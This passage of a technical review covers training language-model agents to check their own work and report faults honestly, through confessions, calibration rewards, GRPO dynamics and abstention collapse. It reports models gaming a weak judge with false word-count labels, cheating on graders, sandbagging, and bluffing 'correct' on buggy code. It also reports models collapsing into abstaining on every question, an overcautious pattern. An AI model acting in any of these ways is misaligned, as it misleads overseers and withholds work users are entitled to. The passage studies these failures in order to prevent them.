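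The written analysis is the closest thing to a check in this experiment. When the experimenters told the trained model to skip it, the average response on HotpotQA shrank from 249 tokens to 113. The Brier score rose from 0.21 to 0.23 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other datasets. The analysis therefore improved the report but had little effect on accuracy. Under RLCR, it would be worthwhile as long as the extra tokens reduced the reward by less than the improvement in Brier score. The experiment does not show whether a model would choose to write the analysis, because the training prompt required it.

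*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) trains agents that use tools and notes that RLCR gives right and wrong answers the same reward when the agent reports zero confidence, which may make learning depend too much on the mix of training examples. The paper's alternative gives every right answer a reward of at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. A wider margin makes repairs more valuable, but it does not by itself increase what the agent gains from knowing that its work is faulty.

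*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extends the method to tasks with many steps. A Qwen2.5-7B agent carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and stated at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. The rewards combined a version of the Brier score with a term that kept the stated probabilities from bunching together. Training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing task success.

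The agent mainly learned to recognize hard tasks. It could tell from the first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Checking finished work requires that second distinction. An agent that knows it completes 70% of jobs like this one still has to open the invoice page to find out whether this attempt failed. Hathidara trained each version only once in the live simulation and did not measure whether the agent gathered more evidence before stating its confidence.

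### Confessions

A developer cannot learn from a single number which page crashes. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a fuller report called a confession, a second output that is separate from the main answer and that OpenAI judges and trains only for honesty. After the model answers, OpenAI uses a system message to ask it to list the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and name any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

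A separate reward model grades the confession on whether its list is complete, its assessment is accurate and its uncertainties are covered. This grade affects only the reward for the confession, not the reward for the main answer. An agent that cheated on a test can therefore keep the reward for passing it and earn more by admitting that it cheated. The separation removes the reason to leave a fault out of the confession, but the main answer may still claim that the job is done, because a false claim there earns the same reward as before.

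OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as breaking instructions or exploiting a grader. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so if it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed. Almost all missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake.

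In another experiment, the same weak judge graded both the answers and the confessions. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted poorly, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that were not that length. As training continued, the judge became worse at detecting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

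*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions before and after a newer round of this training. Training made the model more likely to report its misbehaviour as a failure to follow an instruction, where it had previously been unsure whether the misbehaviour had occurred. This could reflect greater honesty, a more thorough search for mistakes, or both. Confessions apparently got worse on a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly to avoid a consequence of scoring well. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid the consequence.

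### When a confession rewards looking

A confession can contain only what the agent already knows or can still find out. If the agent never opened the invoice page and no longer has access to the program, it can say that it did not test the page, but it cannot report the crash. In the letter-writing task, the model could still count the words because the letter was part of its input.

The timing of a check matters because the confession's reward applies only to the confession. That reward doesn't reinforce a test the agent ran while changing the database, even if the test made the later confession more accurate. If the agent cannot repair faults, training on the main reward still discourages that test. In RLCR, by contrast, one reward covers the whole response, so an earlier check shares the credit for a more accurate confidence. Confession training can reinforce checks only if the agent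 can run them as part of the confession. By then the work is finished, so the developer learns about the crash but still receives a broken page.

The incentive to look also depends on the judge. Suppose a confession earns 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise, and the judge always accepts a true statement that the work is right. Let a be the chance that it accepts a true admission of a fault, and h the chance that it accepts a false assurance that all is well. For an agent that would otherwise give that assurance, a check at this stage with no false alarms has the value

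V = (1 − q)·d·(a − h) − c

Once the agent knows of a fault, it gets more reward by admitting it whenever a is larger than h. Making it worthwhile to look for faults requires a larger gap. The usual agent is right 70% of the time, finds 80% of its faults and gives up 0.05 of reward to check, so a must exceed h by more than about 0.21. If the judge accepts 95% of true admissions and 50% of false assurances, V is +0.058. If it accepts 80% of false assurances, V is −0.014, although the agent would still do better to admit any fault it already knew about. Giving credit for merely listing the invoice page as untested would further lower the value of opening it.

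A small independent replication with Qwen3-8B supports the link between confessing and checking. The model had to write five sentences of specified lengths and label each with its word count, but it usually gave the requested count whatever the true length. Its confessions became more honest over 100 training steps. In separate tests, models without confession training made almost no incorrect confessions when told to number every word first, and larger models did more of this counting unprompted. Their errors therefore seem to have come mostly from not checking. However, the training graded confessions against an exact word count, which is a much better grader than most real tasks allow.

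### Faults that nobody has found

Many faults can't be counted exactly. If the agent's confession says that the database job is complete, the judge has to find the invoice crash on its own to know this is false, which is as hard as grading the original work. Critics therefore object that confession training works for faults the judge could recognize anyway but gives the agent little reason to reveal subtle ones. If the judge accepts 99% of false assurances and misunderstands 5% of complicated admissions, the agent earns more by hiding a fault than by admitting it.

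Barak and colleagues reply that the judge can be fallible, as long as honesty is the easiest way to score well. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating gives it a better chance of reward. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but the model can instead show exactly how it cheated, and confirming one specific admission is easier than searching the whole program for faults. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, confessing scores higher on average. They expect this argument to work best for deliberate and serious misconduct, where the model has clear evidence to present.

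The reply is convincing for a known, easily demonstrated fault, such as a hard-coded answer or an invoice page that crashes on request. It is much weaker for a fault the agent has not looked for, because the agent has no evidence to present and the judge may accept its assurance. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a confession may miss problems nobody thought to ask about, because its structure is fixed.

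Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They compare an honest agent with one that gives whatever answer its evaluator would judge to be true. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the two agents behave identically in training and earn the same reward. Later, when the evaluator can be wrong, the honest agent would still report the invoice crash, but the other would report it only if the evaluator would notice it. Training based only on feedback about behaviour therefore cannot guarantee an honest agent. The theorem does not show that training usually produces the dishonest one, so it is compatible with OpenAI's results. However, good results on faults that the experimenters can recognize are weak evidence about faults they cannot.

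*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the report from the work more completely. It trains an honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that stays switched off while the main model works. Honesty training therefore cannot damage the main model's performance on the task, whereas confession training could in principle, because it changes the same weights that do the task. But the adapter also cannot teach the main model to check its work. With shared weights, an agent that learns to look for faults during the confession might also start looking for them during the work, when it could still fix them, but none of these experiments tested whether this happens.

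## How training responds to these payoffs

Training can fail to produce an agent that checks its work even when the value of verification is positive, because GRPO learns only from the rollouts it samples. If the agent tests the invoice page in one rollout out of a hundred, a group of eight rollouts contains a test only about 8% of the time. The other groups provide no information about whether testing increases reward.

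### What a group comparison reinforces

Consider a task on which the agent has two options. It can make a claim that always earns b, or an attempt that earns r with probability p and nothing otherwise. If a group of n rollouts contains k claims, its expected average reward is

(k·b + (n − k)·p·r)/n

GRPO subtracts the average from each reward, which leaves these expected scores:

- Claim: ((n − k)/n)·(b − p·r)
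- Attempt: (k/n)·(p·r − b)

In every group that contains both attempts and claims, the update therefore favours attempts on average if p·r exceeds b, and claims if p·r is below b. For example, suppose b is 0.6, r is 1 and p is 0.7. In a group with six claims and two attempts, each attempt scores +0.075 on average and each claim scores −0.025.

Bottman and Oblomkov, who derive these scores in *Honesty Is a Race*, also calculate how strong the push is. If the agent makes an attempt with probability h, the scores of a group's attempts add up on average to

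(n − 1)·h·(1 − h)·(p·r − b)

The same formula applies to checking if h is the share of rollouts that contain a check and V replaces p·r − b. The push towards checking is strongest when half the rollouts contain a check. It is about 25 times weaker when 1% do, and zero when none do, however large V is.

Noise can also easily hide a weak training signal. For the usual agent, checking lowers the reward by 0.05, and V is +0.07 under a pass-fail reward. Yet in a group with one checked rollout and seven unchecked ones, the checked rollout scores below average about a quarter of the time. This happens when its work is still faulty at the end, or when all the others succeed without checking and it alone loses the 0.05.

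### Unchecked claims against evidence

If the group comparison determines which behaviour training produces, honest behaviour should persist when p·r/b is above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on three kinds of task. In each, one answer earns a guaranteed payoff and the other earns r only if a program confirms it.

- **Code.** The model sees a short Python function and its specification, and half the functions contain a planted error. The verdict "correct" earns b even when it is wrong. The verdict "buggy" earns r only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails.
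- **Logic.** The model sees facts and rules and decides whether a goal follows from them. Saying that it follows earns b without a valid proof and 1 with one. Saying that it does not follow earns r only with a valid list of everything that does.
- **School mathematics.** A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and abstaining earns 0. Adding λ to every payoff changes no comparison within a group, and it turns abstaining into a sure payoff of λ and a right answer into a payoff of 1 + λ. The condition p·r/b > 1 is then Chow's rule.

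When a function is buggy, falsely answering "correct" always earns a reward. In the mathematics task, "I don't know" earns the guaranteed payoff, so the risk there is that the agent learns to abstain on every problem.

The logic puzzles needed proofs two or three levels deep. At each depth, some runs started from a model first trained with a reward for valid evidence only, which raised p. The experimenters call this sharpening. The four logic conditions, two code models and one mathematics model make seven conditions in total. The experimenters counted a run as surviving if the model ended with at least 60% honest verdicts on held-out items where the unchecked verdict is wrong, and as collapsed if it ended with 20% or less. For mathematics, they used the share of problems the model answered instead.

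The table gives p before training and the two ratios that enclose the measured threshold.

| Task and model | p | p·r/b at which all runs collapsed | p·r/b at which all runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two levels, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three levels, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.77 | No collapse seen | 1.07 |
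| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above a ratio of 1 ended in collapse. Four of the six complete ranges contain 1, and the other two lie just below it. This fits the prediction, but some of the ranges are wide, most of the endpoints are each based on a single run, and every code run used one seed. The largest model had 3.8 billion parameters, and no run lasted more than 200 steps.

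The experimenters also left out GRPO's usual division by the spread of rewards. They did not train a model with it, but their calculations suggest that it would lower the threshold on the two-level puzzles to a ratio of about 0.77, where r equals b. If every attempt in a group succeeds and r is only slightly above b, the rewards hardly differ, and dividing by that small spread turns a tiny advantage into a large update.

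The collapsed models' answers had changed, but their activations still differed between puzzles whose goal follows and puzzles whose goal does not. Before training, the experimenters fitted a simple classifier to the activations of the two-level logic model. When they applied it to the collapsed versions without refitting it, it ranked a random pair of puzzles, one of each kind, in the right order 92–99% of the time.

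These tasks resemble self-checking because a model has to look for a fault to find an input that breaks a function. But the grader confirms the input and rewards it directly, whereas an agent's own check usually earns nothing unless it leads to a repair or an honest report. The models also wrote each answer in one response and could not run the function. The results apply most directly to a reward for reporting faults that the grader can reproduce, such as a crash on the invoice page.

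### Improving before the attempts disappear

The comparison of p·r with b uses the value of p at one moment, but p changes during training. When p·r is below b, the update makes attempts rarer, but it also raises p by reinforcing successful attempts over failed ones. The race in the paper's title is between these two effects. Honesty recovers if p·r passes b while attempts are still common, but if attempts disappear first, there are none left to reinforce.

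To separate the effect of improvement from the effect of reward, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with probability equal to the model's starting p, regardless of the evidence. Both rewards had the same expected value at the start, but the random one did not increase with better evidence.

On the two-level puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with real checking fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then climbed back to 68–85% after 160 steps. Their success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87. Most of this gain was real improvement, since the models kept attempting puzzles of the usual difficulty. All four runs with random rewards ended at 1% honest or below. Across nine matched pairs with ratios below 1, all nine runs with random rewards collapsed. Of the nine with real checking, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between.

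The race can rescue only runs that start close to the threshold. On the two-level puzzles, one of two runs survived at a ratio of 0.93 and none did at 0.80. Before the three-level puzzle runs at 0.92, the experimenters recorded a forecast that each run with real checking had a 4–13% chance of recovering. None of the three recovered, but they ended at 20–47% honest, compared with almost zero under random rewards.

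An agent's skill at repairs could have the same effect as p. Suppose the usual agent repairs 15% of the faults it finds. Under a pass-fail reward, V is then −0.014, and training slowly removes the checks. If the repair chance reached 30% while checks were still common, V would be +0.022, and training would begin to reinforce them. But an agent that has stopped checking finds few faults to practise repairing.

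### Spillover between tasks

A model uses the same parameters for every task, so an update on one task changes its behaviour on others. On a function without errors, "correct" is the right verdict and training reinforces it. This also makes "correct" more likely on buggy functions, where it is a bluff. Honest verdicts therefore increase from the first step only if

p·r/b > 1 + κ

where κ is the pull from the error-free functions, measured relative to the push from the buggy ones. (Here p is an average that gives more weight to items on which the model still wavers.) As the verdicts on error-free functions become nearly unanimous, their groups stop providing a signal and κ falls towards zero. Runs with a ratio between 1 and 1 + κ should therefore get worse before they get better.

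For the two code models, 1 + κ corresponds to a ratio of about 2.1 at the start of training. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy functions that the Qwen coder called buggy fell from 66% to 26% after ten steps and to zero after 30, then rose to 39% by step 100. A designer who stopped at step 30 would have concluded that the reward had failed. When the experimenters trained the coder on buggy functions alone, there was no dip, and it called 92% of them buggy after ten steps. But by step 30 it also called every error-free function buggy.

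The spillover also limits how much a designer should reward finding faults, because too large a reward leads to more false alarms. Before reinforcement learning, the coder and Phi called 80% and 74% of the error-free functions correct. After training at a ratio of 2, the figures were 79% and 78%. At a ratio of 3, they were 45% and 52%, so both models called about half of these functions buggy. A false bug report earned nothing, but training pushed the models to say "buggy" on buggy functions strongly enough to override this. Measurements on the untrained models had put the ceiling at a ratio of about 2.2.

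### When the fallback takes over

Credit for honestly reporting failure is also a sure payoff, so it can lead an agent to report failure instead of attempting the task. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, studied a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value c for a fallback, such as abstaining, undoing a change or stopping in a safe place. Their c is the credit A of the earlier sections, not the cost of a check.

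The simplest test was a maze with a goal that the agent could always reach within 50 steps and a safe square that was much easier to reach. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. The agent was a network with four million parameters. With the fallback credit A set to 0.4, both GRPO and RLOO, a related method that does not divide by the spread of rewards, trained the agent within a few updates to head for the safe square every time. With RLOO, the agent almost never fell back at a credit of 0.1. At 0.2, it still reached the goal sometimes, but its success rate soon stopped rising. At every tested credit of 0.3 or more, it learned to fall back every time.

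An agent that reaches the goal in 20% of its attempts earns an average reward of 0.2 by trying and 0.4 by falling back, so the group comparison pushes it toward falling back. It could learn to solve the maze nearly every time, but it stops trying too early.

A second effect makes the collapse hard to reverse. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability s and otherwise falls back. Its expected reward is s + A·(1 − s), and the slope of this with respect to the log-odds of success is

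(1 − A)·s·(1 − s)

When A is 0.4 and s is 0.001, the slope is only 0.0006. It still points towards success, but it is too small to move the agent there in a reasonable time.

Arora and colleagues therefore changed the objective. Their method, GracefulRL, maximizes

(1 − A)·log(chance of success) + A·log(1 − chance of error)

The slope of a probability's logarithm is the slope of the probability divided by the probability. This division removes the factor s that made the ordinary slope so small. In the same example, the new slope is (1 − A)·(1 − s), or about 0.6, which is a thousand times larger.

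The training program approximates this objective with sampled groups. It divides a fixed weight of 1 − A among the successes in a group, so one success counts as much as several together, and divides a weight of A among all rollouts without an error. Take a group with one success, three fallbacks and four errors, again with A at 0.4:

| Outcome | Score with the ordinary reward | Score with GracefulRL |
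|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.725 | +0.575 |
| Fallback | +0.125 | −0.025 |
| Error | −0.275 | −0.125 |

The ordinary reward reinforces each fallback, while GracefulRL slightly discourages it because the group includes a success. A group that contains only fallbacks produces no update under either method, so GracefulRL also needs an occasional success. Larger groups improved its results in the maze, especially at higher credits.

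The new objective also changes which behaviour is best. Under the ordinary reward, an agent whose attempts succeed with probability p does best by always trying when p is above A and never trying when p is below it. Under GracefulRL, it should still always try when p is above A, but when p is below A, it should try a fraction (1 − A)/(1 − p) of the time. For example, if A is 0.8 and p is 0.1, it should try 22% of the time. Those attempts reduce its expected reward for now but give it a chance to improve.

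Arora and colleagues trained two language models on mathematics with a mixture of five credits from 0 to 0.8. A sentence in each prompt told the model how cautious to be. On problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, the larger model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time under the most optimistic instruction and 8.9% under the most cautious. Its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points, which is at least a seventh of its right answers, because it got at most 20.9% right under the optimistic instruction. These figures compare two prompts for the same trained model. When they trained the smaller model with RLOO and a credit of 0.4, it ended up abstaining on every training problem. With GracefulRL, it solved 21% and abstained on 58%.

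The experiment closest to an agent's work used Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game. Avoiding the mines without clearing the board counted as a fallback. A model trained only for success won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. GracefulRL with a credit of 0.5 won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%, while RLOO with the same credit collapsed to never clearing the board. Credit for caution can therefore raise success in some tasks, perhaps because careful play leaves a board that is easier to win. But a credit of 0.25 gave no such gain, with 66.0% of games won. Arora and colleagues did not train coding agents or test longer tasks.

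### How a penalty can silence good answers

A penalty for wrong answers creates the same danger, since abstaining then avoids a loss. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study a reward of +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They prove that training can drive a model towards refusing everything if answering every question loses reward on average, abstaining is a separate action, and the questions share the parameters that decide whether to answer.

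Developers often try to prevent such drift with a KL penalty, an extra term that lowers the objective as the model moves away from its starting version. Let σ be the chance that the model answers, v the log-odds of answering, v₀ their starting value and m the expected reward for an answer. If β is the strength of the penalty, the combined push on v is

σ·(1 − σ)·(m − β·(v − v₀))

When the model hardly ever answers, σ is close to zero and the whole expression shrinks with it. The training pressure to answer more often therefore weakens along with the pressure that made the model answer less.

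The average reward keeps rising as a model learns to refuse every question, so a designer can't detect the problem from the reward curve. If a model is right 40% of the time, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 4, answering everything earns an average of −2 per question. Refusing more often moves that average towards 0. Che and colleagues show that, under their conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

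They tested this on Qwen2.5 models with short factual questions, mixed so that answering all of them would lose reward. In all three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the median chance of answering a set of questions the model knew well fell from 100% to below 1% within ten updates. When they forced it to answer, it still got 94–97% of them right. In a control, they kept the hard questions but removed their reward signal, and the model went on answering the easy ones. The penalties for questions it didn't know had therefore made it stop answering ones it knew. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the chance of answering also collapsed within ten updates, stayed low for about 6,000 more, and then recovered.

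This may explain why Mohamadi and colleagues' model abstained on every puzzle when the penalty was 20 but not when it was 5. At the accuracy the model reached without a penalty, answering every puzzle would have earned about +0.1 per puzzle with a penalty of 5 and about −2.15 with a penalty of 20.

GRPO's division by the spread adds another problem. Suppose a group of G rollouts contains one answer and G − 1 abstentions. If the answer earns R, its distance from the average is R·(G − 1)/G, and the spread is |R|·√(G − 1)/G. Dividing one by the other gives

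+√(G − 1) if the answer is right, −√(G − 1) if it is wrong

The size of the penalty cancels out only once answers have become rarer than about one per group. A designer who sets a penalty of 9, intending the model to answer only when it is 90% sure, then gets a threshold of 50%, the same as for a penalty of 1.

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, as in RLCR, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers only after training. The reward for right answers needs more weight than the calibration score, and they gave it twice as much. In three runs with the small model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions the system answered rose from 47% to about 80%. They read the confidence from the model's activations with a small trained classifier, so the experiments do not show that a model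 would learn to state it in words. For an agent, the equivalent would be to require a finished attempt and a confidence estimate with every rollout, so that training can never reinforce giving up.

### Avoiding early over-abstention

The danger of learning to abstain too much is greatest early in training, when an agent fails often. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on factual questions with TruthRL's three-valued reward. Many early groups of responses contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so training reinforced abstaining before the model had found many right answers. With the smallest batches, Llama 3.1-8B soon abstained on every question, after which all rewards were equal and learning stopped. Larger batches prevented this, but accuracy still dropped early in training.

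The same obstacle applies to checking when the agent often reports failure and rarely checks. Suppose an agent early in training does the work right 30% of the time and cannot repair its faults. A false claim loses 1, a report of failure earns 0, and a check finds 80% of faults and lowers the reward by 0.05. The last column shows how strongly training pushes the agent toward or away from each policy, calculated as the policy's share of rollouts times its reward relative to the average.

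| Policy | Share of rollouts | Expected reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim success unchecked | 88% | −0.40 | −0.044 |
| Report failure unchecked | 10% | 0 | +0.035 |
| Check first | 2% | +0.11 | +0.009 |

Checking earns the most reward, but training reinforces reports of failure almost four times as strongly because they are five times as common. The agent may therefore learn to give up long before it learns to check. A designer could counter this by showing the agent examples of checked work before reinforcement learning begins.

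As a remedy, Gao and colleagues make the reward for abstaining depend on whether any response in the group is right. Abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one response is right, and +1 if none is. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use this adaptive reward and the other half use a plain pass-fail reward, under which a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions produces no update. In the second stage, all questions use the adaptive reward.

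The table shows results for Llama 3.1-8B on the test questions of the same dataset.

| Training reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Pass-fail | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Three-valued | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| KARL, pass-fail only in the first stage | 55.5% | 0% | 44.5% |

Training with KARL produced more right answers than training with the three-valued reward, but also more wrong ones. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, KARL scores higher with Llama (0.26 per question against 0.23) but lower with Qwen2.5-7B (0.02 against 0.07). KARL's advantage therefore depends on the model and on how much a user minds errors.

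In the last row, the whole first stage used pass-fail rewards, and the model stopped abstaining. The second stage rewarded abstention generously but could not bring it back, because no sampled response contained an abstention to reinforce. Likewise, a designer who plans to reward checks or honest reports later must keep some of them in the rollouts from the start.

Like Pan and colleagues' adjustment, the adaptive reward can encourage the agent to give up on hard tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds in one attempt out of twenty, and a group contains seven attempts and one abstention. All seven attempts fail 70% of the time, and when they do, the abstention gets the same reward as a right answer would.

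### Changing the reward as the agent improves

These results suggest that a designer should choose payoffs to suit the agent's current success rate and revise them as that rate changes. Under Bottman and Oblomkov's rule for when to revise them, the designer first sets a high reward for confirmed evidence and lowers it only once p·r/b, with p measured on the trained model, would still be above 1 after the reduction.

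They tested the rule on the two-level puzzles by training for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cutting the reward to a level that gave the original model a ratio of 0.95. Training had raised p to about 0.87, so the same reward gave the trained model a ratio of 1.06. That model stayed 89–99% honest for the next 100 steps and avoided the deep dip in honesty seen in models trained at the lower reward from the start. When rewards in the first phase were random instead, p did not rise, and honesty fell to 29% after the cut before ending at 83%. The high-reward phase therefore works better if the grader checks the evidence.

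The benefit was larger on the three-level puzzles, where sharpening served as the generous phase and raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. Three runs from the sharpened model stayed at least 67% honest at a reward level where models without this phase ended 20–47% honest. The evidence is still limited, because these three runs shared a starting model and the two-level test was a single run.

Arora and colleagues tried continuously adjusting the credit to a fixed fraction of the agent's current success rate. This kept the maze agent from collapsing, but GracefulRL succeeded more often and made fewer errors. In mathematics, the adjusted credit could also lead the model to stop abstaining.

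None of these experiments let an agent decide whether to run a test, but the formulas from the earlier sections show how much the right payoffs can vary. The next table covers the agent that cannot repair its faults and gives the earlier range of credits for honest reports at other success rates.

| Chance that the work is right | Credits that make checking the best policy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08 to 0.42 |
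| 50% | 0.13 to 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.21 to 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.63 to 0.92 |

No single credit works at both 20% and 90%. A credit of 0.7 would lead the weak agent to report failure every time, while a credit of 0.3 would lead the strong one to claim success without checking. The designer would have to start with a low credit and raise it as the agent improves. This has the same effect as Bottman and Oblomkov's cut, because both keep the sure payoff small compared with the reward for real work until the agent can earn that reward often.

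A fixed deduction for each check can discourage checking both early and late in training. Suppose the agent's first attempts are right half the time at the start, and it repairs only 10% of the faults it finds. With a pass-fail reward and a deduction of 0.05, V is −0.01. Once the agent repairs 50% of the faults it finds, V rises to +0.15. If its first attempts later become right 90% of the time, V falls back to −0.01. Without the deduction, V would be positive at all three points. A designer could therefore leave the deduction out until the agent has learned to repair its faults, then keep it below 0.04 if the agent should still check its work when 90% of its first attempts are right.
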